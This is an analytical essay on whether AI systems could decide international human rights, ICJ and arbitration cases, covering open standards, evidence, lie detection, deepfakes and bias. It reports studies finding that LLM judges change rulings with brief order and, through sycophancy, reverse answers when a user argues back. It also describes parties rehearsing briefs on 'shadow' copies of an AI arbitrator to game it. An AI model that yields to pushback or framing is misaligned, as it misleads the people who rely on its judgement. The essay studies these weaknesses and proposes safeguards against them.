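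Proportionality is another open standard. A court asks whether a restriction on a right serves a proper aim and goes no further than that aim justifies, which means weighing things that have no common unit. In *Tergek v. Türkiye*, the European Court of Human Rights held that a prison could withhold printouts and photocopies sent to a prisoner. It found the restriction proportionate because outsiders could hide messages in large bundles of loose paper and staff could not reasonably check them all.

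Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, tested GPT-5.4 on this case and others about freedom of expression. They gave the model the court's statement of the facts, the relevant national law and a list of the precedents the court had cited, and asked it to reason to a finding of violation or no violation. They tried three sets of instructions: minimal ones, an expert's step-by-step method, and a method the model first extracted from the court's own guide. Three senior law students then compared the model's reasoning with the court's in 22 cases.

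Even with minimal instructions, GPT-5.4 nearly always addressed whether the state had interfered with the right, whether the interference was lawful, whether it had a legitimate aim and whether it was necessary in a democratic society. The students rated the completeness of these steps at about 4 out of 5. They found the most serious shortcomings in the last step, which covers proportionality. In *Tergek* the model missed the point about the workload of prison staff, and elsewhere its conclusions were vague where the court's were firm.

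GPT-5.4 correctly predicted the court's decision in 77% to 82% of the cases, depending on the instructions. But the court had found a violation in 77% of them, so a program that always answered "violation" would have done about as well. Better reasoning was not associated with better predictions either (the correlation was 0.08). Still, the model never saw the parties' submissions, where a government's lawyers would raise the burden on prison staff. One older model's work on 22 cases is weak evidence about what a current system could do with a full case file.

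A model can also settle the meaning of an open standard without showing that there was a choice. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes this risk in legal interpretation. When asked what a contested word means, a model may present one reading as a fact about language, although that reading contains a value judgement the judge might not share. The answer then omits the rival readings that the parties are arguing over. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) tested models on the ordinary meaning of legal terms and found that their answers varied with the form of the question and agreed only moderately, at best, with people's answers.

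Both problems are worst when a judge asks the model for a single answer. An arbitrator who asks for the best argument for the *Tecmed* reading, then for the *Glamis* reading, gets useful help from the model and keeps the choice between them explicit. The arbitrator still makes that choice, which is the task that the defenders of human judges care about.

### Changing the law

Human rights courts also develop the law as they apply it. *Tyrer v. United Kingdom* (1978) concerned a schoolboy whom a court on the Isle of Man had sentenced to a birching. The European Court of Human Rights called the European Convention on Human Rights a "living instrument" that judges must read in the light of present-day conditions. It held that the punishment was degrading, although birching had wide support on the island.

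The European Court of Human Rights sometimes reverses itself. Transgender people in the United Kingdom asked it to require legal recognition of their gender and lost in 1986, 1990 and 1998, by votes of 12–3, 10–8 and 11–9. In *Christine Goodwin v. United Kingdom* (2002), the court ruled unanimously for the applicant on much the same question.

Judges who adapt open standards to changing times need to base their rulings on more than their own sense of how times have changed. The Strasbourg court often argues from "European consensus". According to a project report by the Swiss Network for International Studies (SNIS 2020), this lets the court draw on standards that have emerged in national law and international organisations. Scholars think that such arguments add to the legitimacy of its rulings and make national judges and lawyers more likely to heed them. But consensus is an open standard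 too. In *Goodwin*, European states still had no common approach, and the court relied instead on a continuing international trend. The Convention did not specify how far a trend had to go before the court could rely on it.

### Fikfak and Helfer's argument

Living-instrument interpretation is central to the most developed argument against AI judges in international law. Helfer and Fikfak (2025), in *Automating International Human Rights Adjudication*, a law journal article that they later summarised on Verfassungsblog, start from four features of human rights courts:

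1. These courts are a last resort, so they have a responsibility to examine each claim with care.
2. Their decisions are final, with rare exceptions, so the decision has to be sound the first time.
3. Their decisions have effects across borders. Other states and international bodies treat them as persuasive, which means that a bad ruling can spread.
4. They read treaties as living instruments and extend protection to new situations, whereas an algorithm that has learned from past rulings tends to reproduce them.

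Helfer and Fikfak sort the possible uses of automation in courts into six functions. They conclude that a court should use an automated tool only if it preserves the discretion, fairness and individual attention of human judging. Deciding whether a state has broken a treaty depends on those qualities more than any other step does, so they reject both fully automating that decision and giving judges software that predicts it.

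| Function | What the software does | Their position |
|---|---|---|
| Content capture | Digitises paper files | Accept |
| If-then calculation | Applies fixed criteria, such as time limits | Accept for simple, early decisions |
| Decision trees and precedent guidance | Takes staff and judges through set steps; suggests precedents, including old ones to reconsider | Weigh benefits against bias |
| Summary and translation | Shortens complaints, translates key texts | Weigh benefits against bias |
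| Similarity clustering | Groups complaints that allege similar violations by the same state | Accept for finding repetitive cases |
| Prediction | Estimates whether the state violated the treaty | Reject |

Clustering is a borderline case. The summary strongly endorses it, while the article's abstract, on OxTalks, includes it among the tools whose benefits courts must weigh against bias. The abstract also accepts automated recommendations on straightforward questions of admissibility and on the amount of damages.

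Fikfak (2021) reported that Robert Spano, president of the European Court of Human Rights, had announced that the court was looking beyond case management to algorithmic decision-making for new applications. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Presentation on AI and International Adjudication* (2025) reported that international courts were already using AI for case management, research and administrative support.

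The first two steps of the argument apply to decisions on admissibility as much as to decisions on violations. The Strasbourg court rejects the great majority of applications as inadmissible, and for those applicants that is the only decision they will get from a court of last resort. If finality is a reason for a human to decide the merits, it is also a reason for real human attention to admissibility, which a staff lawyer who approves hundreds of automated recommendations may not provide. Helfer and Fikfak seem aware of this difficulty, since they ask whether decisions that a court makes with automated help should remain final, given the doubts about how well people can supervise these systems. States could create a right of appeal to a human panel, which would considerably weaken the argument from finality.

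The argument also loses force outside human rights law. An investor-state tribunal is rarely a last resort, since investors can usually go straight to it. In commercial arbitration, the parties agreed that the decision would be final, and the award seldom affects anyone else. The ICJ's judgments, however, are final and have wide influence, so the second and third steps of the argument apply fully.

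### Whether software must repeat the past

The fourth step's claim about technology fairly described the software that researchers first used to predict the Strasbourg court's decisions. The first systematic study to do this from text, whose abstract appears on The Living Library, used classifiers, programs that sort cases into "violation" and "no violation". The researchers turned each case into counts of word sequences and topics. The program learned which of these were associated with a violation in past cases, then used those associations to classify new ones. It was right 79% of the time on average, and the facts of the case were the best predictor.

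A program like that cannot conclude that the old cases were wrong. Transgender applicants had lost three cases against the United Kingdom by 1998, and a program trained on those rulings would presumably have predicted another loss in *Goodwin*. Retraining it after 2002 would have taught it the new law, but only because human judges had already changed the law.

LLMs also learn from past text, but a user can give them instructions in words. For this reason, *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares them with judges, who start from past cases but can go beyond them. On this account, a judge extends the pattern of earlier cases until several extensions fit equally well, and then chooses between them on grounds such as justice or policy. An LLM extends the patterns in its training data, and its developers then train it to follow stated principles where the most likely continuation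 would be a bad answer.

Some evidence suggests that instructions move a model away from the recorded outcome, but only part of the way. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 110 US Supreme Court cases, each with one majority opinion and one dissent. With only the facts and the legal question, the models gave the majority's answer 91% of the time. The researchers think this was mostly because the models recalled the ruling. Next, the researchers described the legal philosophy of one of the judges, without giving the name, and asked the models how that judge would answer. The description was based on the judge's earlier opinions and covered fourteen leanings, such as whether a constitution's meaning is fixed or evolves.

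| | Facts and question only | With the judge's philosophy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct for a judge in the majority | 91% | 83% |
| Correct for a judge in dissent | 9% | 41% |
| Correct overall | 50% | 62% |

The best model, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 71%. The models could evidently use a philosophy to reach a result that the court had rejected, but in most dissents they still sided with the majority. In a new case, a model would have no ruling to recall, so past decisions may influence it less than these figures suggest.

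Predicting a dissenter is closer to making new law than it looks, because new law often starts as a dissent. Eight judges in 1990 and nine in 1998 had voted for the transgender applicants, and an LLM that had read their opinions would have had most of the argument for *Goodwin*. It could have written a competent judgment for either side. The difficult decision was whether the Court should change its position in 2002.

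A court that wanted an AI system to make such decisions would have to tell it how readily to depart from precedent, and whoever wrote that instruction would be making law for every later case. States elect ICJ judges with some idea of their views, but they have no procedure for agreeing on an instruction. However, states could read and debate an instruction, whereas a judge's philosophy emerges slowly, over years of opinions. A court could also run a case under several versions of the instruction to see whether the result changed.

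Without instructions, the model will apply leanings of its own. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) measured how far models endorse restrictions on rights in invented scenarios, based first on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and then on matching articles of the European Convention on Human Rights. Each model's pattern of answers was much the same under both. Some consistency is to be expected because the two texts protect similar rights, but a court would still want to know a model's leanings before using it.

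These leanings do not necessarily favour governments. GPT-5.4 leaned towards finding violations in the free expression cases, because most of them end that way, even though the fear behind the status quo objection is that software will stop protection from growing. Raina and colleagues warn that such a system could go wrong in the minority of cases where the state was justified. Respondent governments have as much reason as applicants to worry about these leanings.

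Afrouzi (2024) argues in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* that even if an AI system always forecast what a good human judge would decide, its output would not be a decision made for legal reasons, because it would come from correlations between patterns in legal texts. Caputo's comparison partly answers this objection, since judges also work from patterns in earlier cases. Whether that reply succeeds depends on what counts as having a reason, which no benchmark can settle. A party who only wants the correct result may not care whether it was reached for legal reasons.

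### How little there is to learn from

Some courts have far more past decisions than others. The Strasbourg court has delivered more than 20,000 judgments, while the ICJ has had about 200 cases. Even the Strasbourg judgments are an uneven sample. Helfer and Fikfak note that early studies of the court included so many cases against Ukraine that their results may not generalise well to other countries.

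Investor-state arbitration falls between the two courts in number of cases, with well over a thousand known. Many of these settled, and ICSID, the World Bank's centre for such disputes, can publish an award only if both sides consent. Landau, citing a 2023 UN report, gives figures that total 175 investor claims against environmental measures up to 2021, one of the busiest and most contested categories. Tribunals need not follow one another, and in published awards they have interpreted the same phrase in conflicting ways. Commercial arbitration awards are mostly confidential.

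A shortage of decided cases is a serious obstacle for a classifier, which needs many of the same kind. It matters less for an LLM, which also learns from treaties, textbooks, pleadings and commentary, much as a new arbitrator does. Testing the LLM is the greater problem. Raina and colleagues found that models memorise older judgments, especially famous ones, so they limited their test to 30 recent ones.

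### Judicial diplomacy

International judges make some decisions that never appear in their reasons, such as how broadly to rule. In 2008 the UN General Assembly asked the ICJ whether Kosovo's declaration of independence was in accordance with international law. The court answered in 2010, by ten votes to four, that the declaration did not violate international law. It did not say whether Kosovo was a state or had a right to secede, because the Assembly had not asked. A broader answer could have alarmed governments with separatist regions.

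Judges also choose how much to leave to the parties. In 1997 the ICJ held that Hungary and Slovakia had each acted unlawfully over a joint project to dam the Danube, and it told them to negotiate a solution. In *Hirst v. United Kingdom (No. 2)* (2005), the Strasbourg court held that a blanket ban on voting by convicted prisoners violated the Convention, but it let the British legislature decide which prisoners should vote. The British government still resisted the ruling for more than a decade.

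A court also has good reason to want a large majority, since Myanmar's government used the split in the Rohingya case to attack the judgment. If narrowing one paragraph will win over two doubtful judges, the drafting committee must decide whether their votes are worth the lost clarity. A single AI system would be quicker because it would have no colleagues to persuade, but nobody would press it towards language that judges from different legal traditions could all sign.

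The published experiments on AI judges have hardly tested this skill. Chatbots can draft plausible treaty clauses and suggest arguments that might appeal to a particular government, which is part of the skill. But they lack a record of judges doing it, because the ICJ's Statute makes its deliberations secret. A model trained on judgments gets the final wording of a compromise without the alternatives that the judges rejected. Posner also thinks that courts respond to political and social pressures that would be hard to replicate artificially, the University of Chicago Law School reports.

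### Whether judges should be diplomats

There is a respectable case that judges should not consider what a government will tolerate. Investor-state arbitration exists largely because its founders thought so. In the 1960s Aron Broches, who led the work on the treaty that created ICSID, wanted to move investment disputes out of diplomacy and into law. Under that treaty a government may not take up its own investor's claim through diplomatic channels once the case has gone to arbitration. On this view, judges who consider what governments will tolerate reward those that tolerate least. The weaker party wins less because its opponent is stubborn, and it cannot answer an argument that the judges never disclose. An AI system that ignored what governments will tolerate would, on this view, be an improvement.

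Landau argues that the attempt to take politics out of investment disputes has failed, because the disputes are political. In *von Pezold v. Zimbabwe*, about the seizure of mainly white-owned farms under a land reform programme, the tribunal refused to hear four indigenous communities. Landau calls the result understandable, but the process drew wide criticism. In the Tethyan case, Pakistan's Supreme Court had at least eight petitions before it on the social and legal consequences of the mine, while the arbitrators treated the matter as one between the company and the state. Landau blames the procedure, which was designed for commercial disputes and has arbitrators wait for two opponents to tell them what matters. He would move such cases towards an inquiry that hears everyone affected.

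Landau's examples weaken both the case for human arbitrators and the case for replacing them with AI. On his account, the human arbitrators in these examples did not show the political judgement that is supposed to make humans indispensable. An AI arbitrator under the same procedure would work from the same narrow file. Under the procedure Landau wants, software could greatly help with reading thousands of submissions from affected communities, but somebody would still have to decide how much weight each interest deserved.

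The best reply to the case against judicial diplomacy is that international judgments are weakly enforced. A judgment that a government ignores does little for the winner and may make the next government bolder. Tamar Meshel, a legal scholar whom Landau quotes, wants arbitrators between states to return to an older role, part judge and part diplomat, and look for a compromise that both sides can live with. She adds that this works only if the states are committed to it. Without that commitment, a tribunal that imposes a compromise takes something from the party with the better legal claim.

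Political judgement is easiest to justify in the scope, wording and remedy of a judgment, and hardest to justify in deciding who was right. In *Hirst* the prisoner won on the law, and the court showed restraint in the remedy. Few people would defend the court if it had ruled against him because ministers were angry. The need for political judgement counts against delegating sensitive cases between states entirely to AI. It is a weaker objection to having AI draft the finding on whether a state broke its obligations, provided that human judges then decide how far the ruling should reach and what the losing government must do.

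## Witnesses and disputed evidence

A tribunal has to decide what happened before it can judge whether a state's conduct was fair, proportionate or genocidal. Many lawyers think that a judge who watches a person testify learns something that isn't in the transcript and that software working from the file would miss. This argument depends on two weak assumptions, that international courts rely heavily on watching witnesses and that judges are good at telling honest witnesses from liars.

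### How international courts find facts

The ICJ relies mainly on written evidence, which each state attaches to its pleadings. Legal Action Worldwide's *Rohingya genocide* (2026) describes live testimony from victims as rare in a case between states.

The court's first contested case, *Corfu Channel* (1949), shows most of its methods. In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. Britain could not prove directly that Albania knew about the mines. The court reasoned that because a state controls the evidence on its own territory, its opponent may rely more freely on inference, provided the inferences leave no room for reasonable doubt. The court sent naval experts to the coast. They concluded that Albanian lookouts would have seen the minelaying, and the court held Albania responsible.

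Britain also called a former Yugoslav naval officer, who testified that he had seen Yugoslav ships loading mines. The court heard him in person but found the accusation against Yugoslavia unproven, because such a serious charge required more certainty than his account gave.

In the Rohingya case, according to Aceris Law's *ICJ Finds Myanmar Responsible For Rohingya Genocide* (2026), the International Court of Justice required "fully conclusive" evidence for genocide itself and a high level of certainty for the claims that Myanmar had failed to prevent or punish it. In *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the international lawyer Marko Milanovic considers "fully conclusive" indistinguishable in practice from the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt.

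The court has also developed criteria for weighing evidence, and Akin lists several from an earlier case between the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. The court is cautious about material that was prepared for the litigation or rests on one source. It prefers evidence produced at the time of the events by people with direct knowledge, and it gives particular weight to statements that harm the side making them. Judges can apply all of these tests without seeing the witness, and software could do the same.

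Findings from UN inquiries are harder to assess because somebody outside the court has already weighed the evidence. The UN Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar asked only whether there were reasonable grounds to believe an allegation. Adnan's *From Fact-finding To Fact-proving At The ICJ* describes how The Gambia and Myanmar argued over the Mission's reports at the January hearings. The Gambia pointed out that the court had once given considerable authority to a UN report on the Srebrenica massacre. Myanmar replied that a report's UN origin proves nothing, and that judges should look at its sources, method and quality, and at the investigators' access to the events.

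Aceris Law explains that the court accepted the Mission's factual reports as generally reliable, largely because of the Mission's methods and the corroboration of its findings. The court gave no weight to outsiders' legal conclusions.

The same approach would suit an AI summary of the evidence. Judges could rely on it for facts as far as they can check its sources and method, and ignore any conclusion it contains about whether the state broke the law. *The Challenges for the ICJ in the Reliance on UN Fact-Finding Reports* (EJIL: Talk!, 2019) suggested calling the people who compile such reports as witnesses, so that the court could probe their findings. For an AI summary, a court could give both parties the same tool and record, and let each look for what the summary left out.

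Unlike the ICJ, investor-state and commercial arbitration tribunals routinely hear live witnesses, and the opposing side's lawyers cross-examine them. Arguments about judging witnesses' credibility therefore have more force in an ordinary contract dispute than in most cases between governments.

### What the genocide finding rested on

The Rohingya case had more live testimony than most at the International Court of Justice, but written evidence still dominated. In discussing how much weight to give the evidence, the court devoted two paragraphs to oral testimony, eight to written statements and 24 to the reports of UN investigators. The Rohingya who testified came from the villages of Min Gyi, Chut Pyin and Maung Nu, and the judges heard them in closed session, as Human Rights Watch's *Rohingya Genocide Case Moves to Judgment* (2026) reported. The court also examined those villages most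 closely, in 39 paragraphs, compared with 23 for all the other locations together.

Live testimony could help to prove what soldiers did in those three places. Genocide also requires an intent to destroy the group, and no document or witness stated that intent outright, so the court inferred it from many facts taken together. The table lists the main facts, and its second column gives the natural source of proof for each kind, since the judges weighed witness accounts, reports and satellite images in combination.

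| Fact supporting the inference of intent | Natural source of proof | What live witnesses could add |
|---|---|---|
| Decades of discriminatory laws on citizenship, marriage and births | The laws and official orders | Their effect on daily life |
| Military-sponsored hate speech | Speeches and records of a coordinated Facebook network | Little |
| Selective burning of Rohingya villages, later resettled by others | Satellite images and UN reports | Who set the fires in their own village |
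| Sexual violence and attacks on children | Survivors' statements, mostly in writing | Direct accounts from three villages |
| Scale of the killing and displacement | Surveys and estimates | Almost nothing |

The last row matters because scale was part of the court's reasoning. *World Court Rules Myanmar Committed Genocide* (The Rio Times, 2026) mentions estimates of up to 2,109 deaths among children under five. No villager could have supplied those estimates or established the overall death toll.

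Myanmar had denied investigators access and failed to look properly into matters within its own knowledge, so the court drew inferences more freely to fill some of the gaps in the evidence, much as it had against Albania. The burden of proof stayed with The Gambia, and the court did not treat Myanmar's refusal to cooperate as a confession.

The judges disagreed over what the facts together proved, not over whether the villagers were telling the truth. According to Akin, the dissenters objected that the majority had diluted the standard of proof by accumulating background material. In *Gambia v. Myanmar*, Cohen and Shany (2026) raise the related worry that the new approach makes genocide hard to distinguish from ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity.

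In probability theory, a fact favours one explanation over another only if it is more likely under the first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of six facts is twice as likely if the army meant to destroy the Rohingya as if it meant only to drive them out. If the facts are independent under each explanation, the ratios multiply, and together the facts favour destruction by 2⁶, or 64 to 1. If a single order to empty the villages by terror would explain all six, the facts after the first add very little, and the combined ratio stays close to 2 to 1.

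Regan reports in *UN top court finds Myanmar guilty of committing genocide against Rohingya minority* that the court gave particular weight to attacks on fleeing Rohingya. An army that only wants people to leave has no obvious reason to shoot them as they go, but a commander might also order such attacks to make sure that nobody came back.

An AI system could do this calculation and show how much the answer depends on assuming the facts are independent. It could not look up the numbers it needs, because there have been too few genocides, and they differ too much, for anyone to estimate those numbers. Human judges have the same problem and rarely state their assumptions.

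### Whether judges can spot a liar

Psychologists have tested lie detection for decades, usually by showing people recordings of speakers who are lying or telling the truth. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 research reports covering 24,483 participants. Participants were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They recognised 47% of lies and 61% of true statements.

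A typical observer judges 47% of liars to be lying, but also 39% of honest people, so a liar is only about 1.2 times as likely as an honest person to be judged a liar. If a judge initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a witness is lying, a bad impression of the witness's demeanour should raise it to about 23%.

Professional experience hardly helps people detect lies. Aamodt and Custer (2006), in *Who Can Best Catch a Liar?*, found that police officers, psychologists and other professionals were right about 55.5% of the time, against 54.2% for students and other members of the public. Confidence didn't predict accuracy either. People seem to fail mainly because liars' behaviour gives very little away. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, concluded that this limits people more than any tendency to look for the wrong signs.

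Defenders of live testimony can fairly object that most of these experiments involved short statements, trivial lies and no other evidence, but higher stakes may not make lies easier to detect. Bond and DePaulo found that speakers who badly want to be believed look more deceptive, so an honest refugee may seem to be lying. The ICJ's judges may also have to rely on an interpreter's tone and pauses; The Gambia's delegation at the hearings included four interpreters.

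In 2000 the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted two brothers, Zoran and Mirjan Kupreškić, of persecution, largely on the evidence of a witness who had been thirteen when attackers killed her father. The trial judges found her confident and convincing. The appeal judges overturned the convictions in 2001, partly because the trial judges had given her confidence too much weight relative to the inconsistencies in her account.

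The better argument for human judgement is that skilled questioning can expose lies. In *Strategic Use of Evidence When Interviewing Suspects*, Hartwig and colleagues (2006) had police trainees question people, some of whom had stolen a wallet in a staged theft. Half the trainees had learned to hold back the evidence at first and give the suspect a chance to contradict it. They judged guilt correctly 85% of the time, compared with 56% for the others. They did well by comparing answers with known facts. A good cross-examiner does the same, and an AI system with the whole record could probably help.

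There is little evidence that AI can detect lies reliably enough for use in court. In *Verbal Lie Detection Using Large Language Models* (2023), Loconte and colleagues trained a small language model on true and false written statements about opinions, memories and plans. It was nearly 80% accurate on the kinds of statement it had trained on, but about as accurate as chance on a kind it had not seen. Markowitz and Levine (2025) tested AI models on recorded interviews. The models correctly classified 86% of the lies but only about 20% of the true statements, so a court that relied on them would disbelieve most truthful witnesses.

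Pérez-Rosas and colleagues (2015) trained software to detect lies using 121 clips from real trials, and reported accuracy of 60% to 75%, better than people. But they decided which witnesses were lying largely from the verdicts, so the software may have learned which witnesses courts disbelieve. Newer models should be much better at finding contradictions in what a witness says, though they can't detect lies from a face if faces carry hardly any information about lying.

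Demeanour should therefore carry almost no weight in a contested finding, and a party shouldn't spend much to have a tribunal observe it. Live hearings can still be worth having for the questions and answers. They may also matter to the witnesses themselves. Some of the Rohingya witnesses travelled from refugee camps in Bangladesh to address the judges, and speaking to people who must listen may matter to them regardless of how well those people detect lies. A human panel could hear the testimony while software checked it against the record.

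### Searching, translating and forging

AI's clearest contribution to fact-finding is reading large numbers of documents, which software did well even before LLMs. *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) compared lawyers' manual searches of large document collections with searches in which software learned from human decisions. The software-assisted searches found about 77% of the relevant documents, against 59% for the manual ones, and a much smaller share of the documents they selected was irrelevant.

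A tribunal needs to know what document-review software missed. If people read a random sample of 3,000 rejected documents and find nothing relevant, then by the 3/*n* rule up to 0.1% of the rejected pile could still be relevant. In a pile of a million, that is up to 1,000 documents, possibly including the order to attack.

Current AI systems translate pleadings in English and French well, but they have little text to learn from in Rohingya, which is mainly a spoken language. Errors are therefore most likely in the statements of Rohingya witnesses, who have the most at stake, and a court should have a human interpreter check any passage that a finding depends on.

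Forged evidence was a problem before AI. In a territorial dispute with Bahrain at the ICJ, Qatar relied on 82 documents that Bahrain called fakes, and eventually stopped using them. Experts could examine the paper, seals and signatures of such documents. Generated video leaves fewer traces, and people are poor at recognizing it. Diel and colleagues (2024) combined 56 papers on detecting AI-made images, audio, video and text, and found that average human accuracy was about 56%, statistically no different from guessing. Detection software helps less than its advertised scores suggest. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra and colleagues, 2025) tested openly available detectors on fakes that had circulated online and found that their performance fell by roughly half from earlier benchmarks.

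A file's history is better evidence than its appearance. According to WITNESS's *The truth cannot be erased* (2026), the Rohingya Genocide Archive holds more than 600 videos, each with its metadata, a record of where it came from and a hash. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if even one pixel does. A matching hash shows that nobody has altered the video since archivists computed the code, but not that the original scene was real. Many survivors never had the chance to create such a record, because platforms deleted graphic footage and Myanmar built security bases on the sites of the killings, so a strict demand for provenance would favour the side that destroyed the evidence.

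Governments are unlikely to let judges upload secret evidence to a foreign company's servers, since they sometimes refuse to show it even to the judges. In *Corfu Channel*, Britain refused to give the court certain naval orders, and the judges decided without them. Witnesses who testify in closed session have as much reason to object to their testimony being uploaded.

Some judges already use AI without giving it confidential evidence. In *Rudimentary AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, Moya Riveros describes using a chatbot for legal research and analysis as an auxiliary judge at Colombia's war crimes court. He never gave it the parties' sensitive data and wrote every sentence himself, and his drafting time for a major case fell from about a year to four months. But this meant he couldn't use the chatbot on much of the evidence, which is where a court with a huge record needs the most help.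 To use AI on that evidence, a court would have to run a model on computers it controls, and states might still object to a model made by a rival state's companies.

The International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals, has particular reason to care about both problems. Its 2017 arrest warrant for the Libyan commander Mahmoud al-Werfalli relied heavily on seven execution videos, and he died before any trial could test them. In 2025 the Associated Press reported that the court's prosecutor had lost his Microsoft email account after the United States sanctioned him. Microsoft denied cutting off the court, which later decided to replace the company's office software with an open-source system.

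In March 2026 the ICC held a conference on AI with the European Society of International Law. The society's programme, *Artificial Intelligence and International Criminal Justice* (2026), shows that the debate had moved well beyond detecting fakes. Judge Gocha Lordkipanidze gave a keynote titled "To Predict or To Judge". Ksenija Turković spoke on how AI shapes the historical record of atrocities, Ganna Yudkivska on "The Right to Challenge What We Cannot Explain", and Carsten Stahn on "AI-proofing" the court's procedure amid a digital divide.

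In a criminal trial, prosecutors who can search millions of files with AI will find evidence that a small defence team working by hand has little chance of answering. If the ICC admits evidence found this way, it should give the defence the same tools and files, and enough time to use them.

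## Bias, manipulation and unexplained decisions

Giving both sides the same files and software doesn't help a party much if the decision-maker favours its opponent. Lawyers check a human arbitrator's independence by asking who appointed and paid the arbitrator and whether they have worked for either side. These questions miss most of what could go wrong with an AI system, which has no career and gains nothing from a ruling. A party should instead ask what can sway the system apart from the merits, who can alter it, which texts shaped it, and whether the reasons it gives are the ones that determined its decision. The party should then compare the answers with how biased human judges are.

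### How partial human judges are

Posner and de Figueiredo (2005), in *Is the International Court of Justice Biased?*, found that ICJ judges voted for their own state about 90% of the time when it was a party. The judges also tended to favour states about as rich as their own. The court's Statute allows judges to sit in cases involving their own state, and a party with no national on the bench may appoint a judge for that case, so the two national votes tend to cancel each other out.

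Investor-state tribunals have a similar design, in which each side chooses one arbitrator. Van den Berg (2010), in *Dissenting Opinions by Party-Appointed Arbitrators in Investment Arbitration*, looked at about 150 decisions and found 34 dissents by party-appointed arbitrators. Nearly all came from the arbitrator the losing side had appointed.

National courts show a milder form of this bias. *Are Judges Political?* (Sunstein et al., 2006) found that judges on US federal appeals courts cast liberal votes 52% of the time if a Democratic president had appointed them and 40% of the time if a Republican had.

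Parties and presidents choose people who already agree with them, so these figures don't prove that an appointment changes anyone's vote. To isolate the effect of appointment, Puig and Strezhnev (2017), in *Affiliation Bias in Arbitration*, gave arbitration professionals a hypothetical case and told them, at random, which side had appointed them. The professionals favoured that side when they divided the legal costs, so some of the partiality comes from the appointment itself.

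An AI system doesn't have to be perfectly neutral to be as impartial as human judges. But human partiality is fairly easy to see, because everyone knows a judge's nationality and who appointed them. Opposing appointments also offset some of it. A model's bias may be invisible, and every copy of the model will share it.

### How far a good advocate can move a model

A judge must be open to persuasion, or hearing the parties would be pointless, but a judge who always sides with the better advocate isn't deciding the case. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) measures where LLMs fall between these extremes.

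Suttle and Lillis chose 15 appeals on which the real judges had split, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models of differing ability acted as advocates and wrote arguments of up to 300 words for each side of each case, 1,200 in all. Suttle and Lillis then gave 20 judge set-ups (models with more or less reasoning switched on) the facts, the legal question and one argument per side, each from a different advocate, with the advocates assigned to sides at random. If advocacy made no difference, each advocate would win half its cases, so any departure from 50% shows how much the judge responded to the advocate.

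| Judge models | Wins by the stronger advocate, average over all pairs | Wins by the strongest advocate over the weakest | Cases in which swapping the order changed the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large closed models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1) | 60–63% | 66–79% | 11–18% |
| Large open models (DeepSeek 3.1, Qwen3-32B) | 64–70% | 75–91% | 16–26% |
| Small models | 58–70% | 63–85% | 22–58% |

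The last column is the most worrying, because the order in which a judge reads two briefs has no legal significance. Suttle and Lillis tested the effect of order on the most unequal pair of advocates, using Gemini 3.1 Pro in place of its predecessor. The steadiest model changed its decision in about one case in nine when the order was swapped. GPT-5 nano on its lowest reasoning setting was the small model that advocates swayed least, but it reversed itself in 58% of cases, so it seems to have been unable to tell a strong argument from a weak one.

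The larger models were responding partly to legal substance. When an advocate argued against a copy of itself and only one had been given the arguments from the real case, the better-informed one won more often in all eight match-ups, though usually by a small margin. But the judge models also responded to something that lawyers don't see, since they consistently rated GPT-4o the least persuasive advocate, while neither of the two law graduates who marked the arguments put it last. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs, so it is hard to say which advocate argued better.

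In a separate test, Suttle and Lillis asked each model to decide a case without hearing any argument, then gave it an argument for the other side, either together with the question or as a user's reply to its answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer in 11% or 18% of trials, depending on the reasoning setting, when the argument came with the question, and in 55% or 66% when it came as a reply. The likely cause is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user that comes from training models to be helpful. A judge who argues with such an assistant and gets it to change its answer has learned little about the case. GPT-5.1 changed its answer less often in response to a user's reply, in 6% to 11% of trials.

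The study has no human comparison group, and Suttle and Lillis say that nobody knows how persuadable a judge should be. All 15 cases were hard ones, where advocacy should matter most, and the models date from late 2025. Legally irrelevant influences can affect human judges too. In *Inside the Judicial Mind*, Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001) asked 167 US magistrate judges to set damages for a badly injured plaintiff. Judges who first had to rule on a meritless motion claiming that the case was worth less than $75,000 awarded $882,000 on average, while the others awarded $1,249,000.

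### Rehearsing against the judge

The American Arbitration Association has offered an AI arbitrator since November 2025. It drafts awards in small construction disputes that depend on documents, and a human arbitrator reviews and signs each award. In *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator* (Er, Smiley and colleagues, 2025), two lawyers expect parties to build "shadow" models that imitate the AI arbitrator and to test arguments on them beforehand. They warn that the side with the most sophisticated tools could gain an advantage.

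Parties already rehearse before retired judges and read everything an arbitrator has published, but they cannot test a hundred versions of a brief on the arbitrator. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI model deciding a close case would rule for a party on 30% of the briefs its lawyers might write. A party that files one version has a 30% chance of winning. If it can test ten versions on an exact copy of the model, and the versions succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one wins is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. The gain would be smaller in practice because real drafts would resemble one another and the opponent could rehearse too.

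Models also have biases that a party could learn. In Suttle and Lillis's trials, the advocate that made more separate arguments won 55% to 59% of the time when a Qwen model was the judge, but only 43% to 45% when Gemini 3 Pro was. A lawyer who knew which model would decide the case could add or drop arguments to suit it.

A tribunal could make it less useful for parties to rehearse their briefs against a model by publishing a list of suitable models and drawing one by lot after the pleadings close. It could also have software reword both briefs several times, run every version with the briefs in both orders, and leave the decision to a human if the result keeps changing. Rewording would remove the benefit of carefully tuned phrases while leaving the legal points intact.

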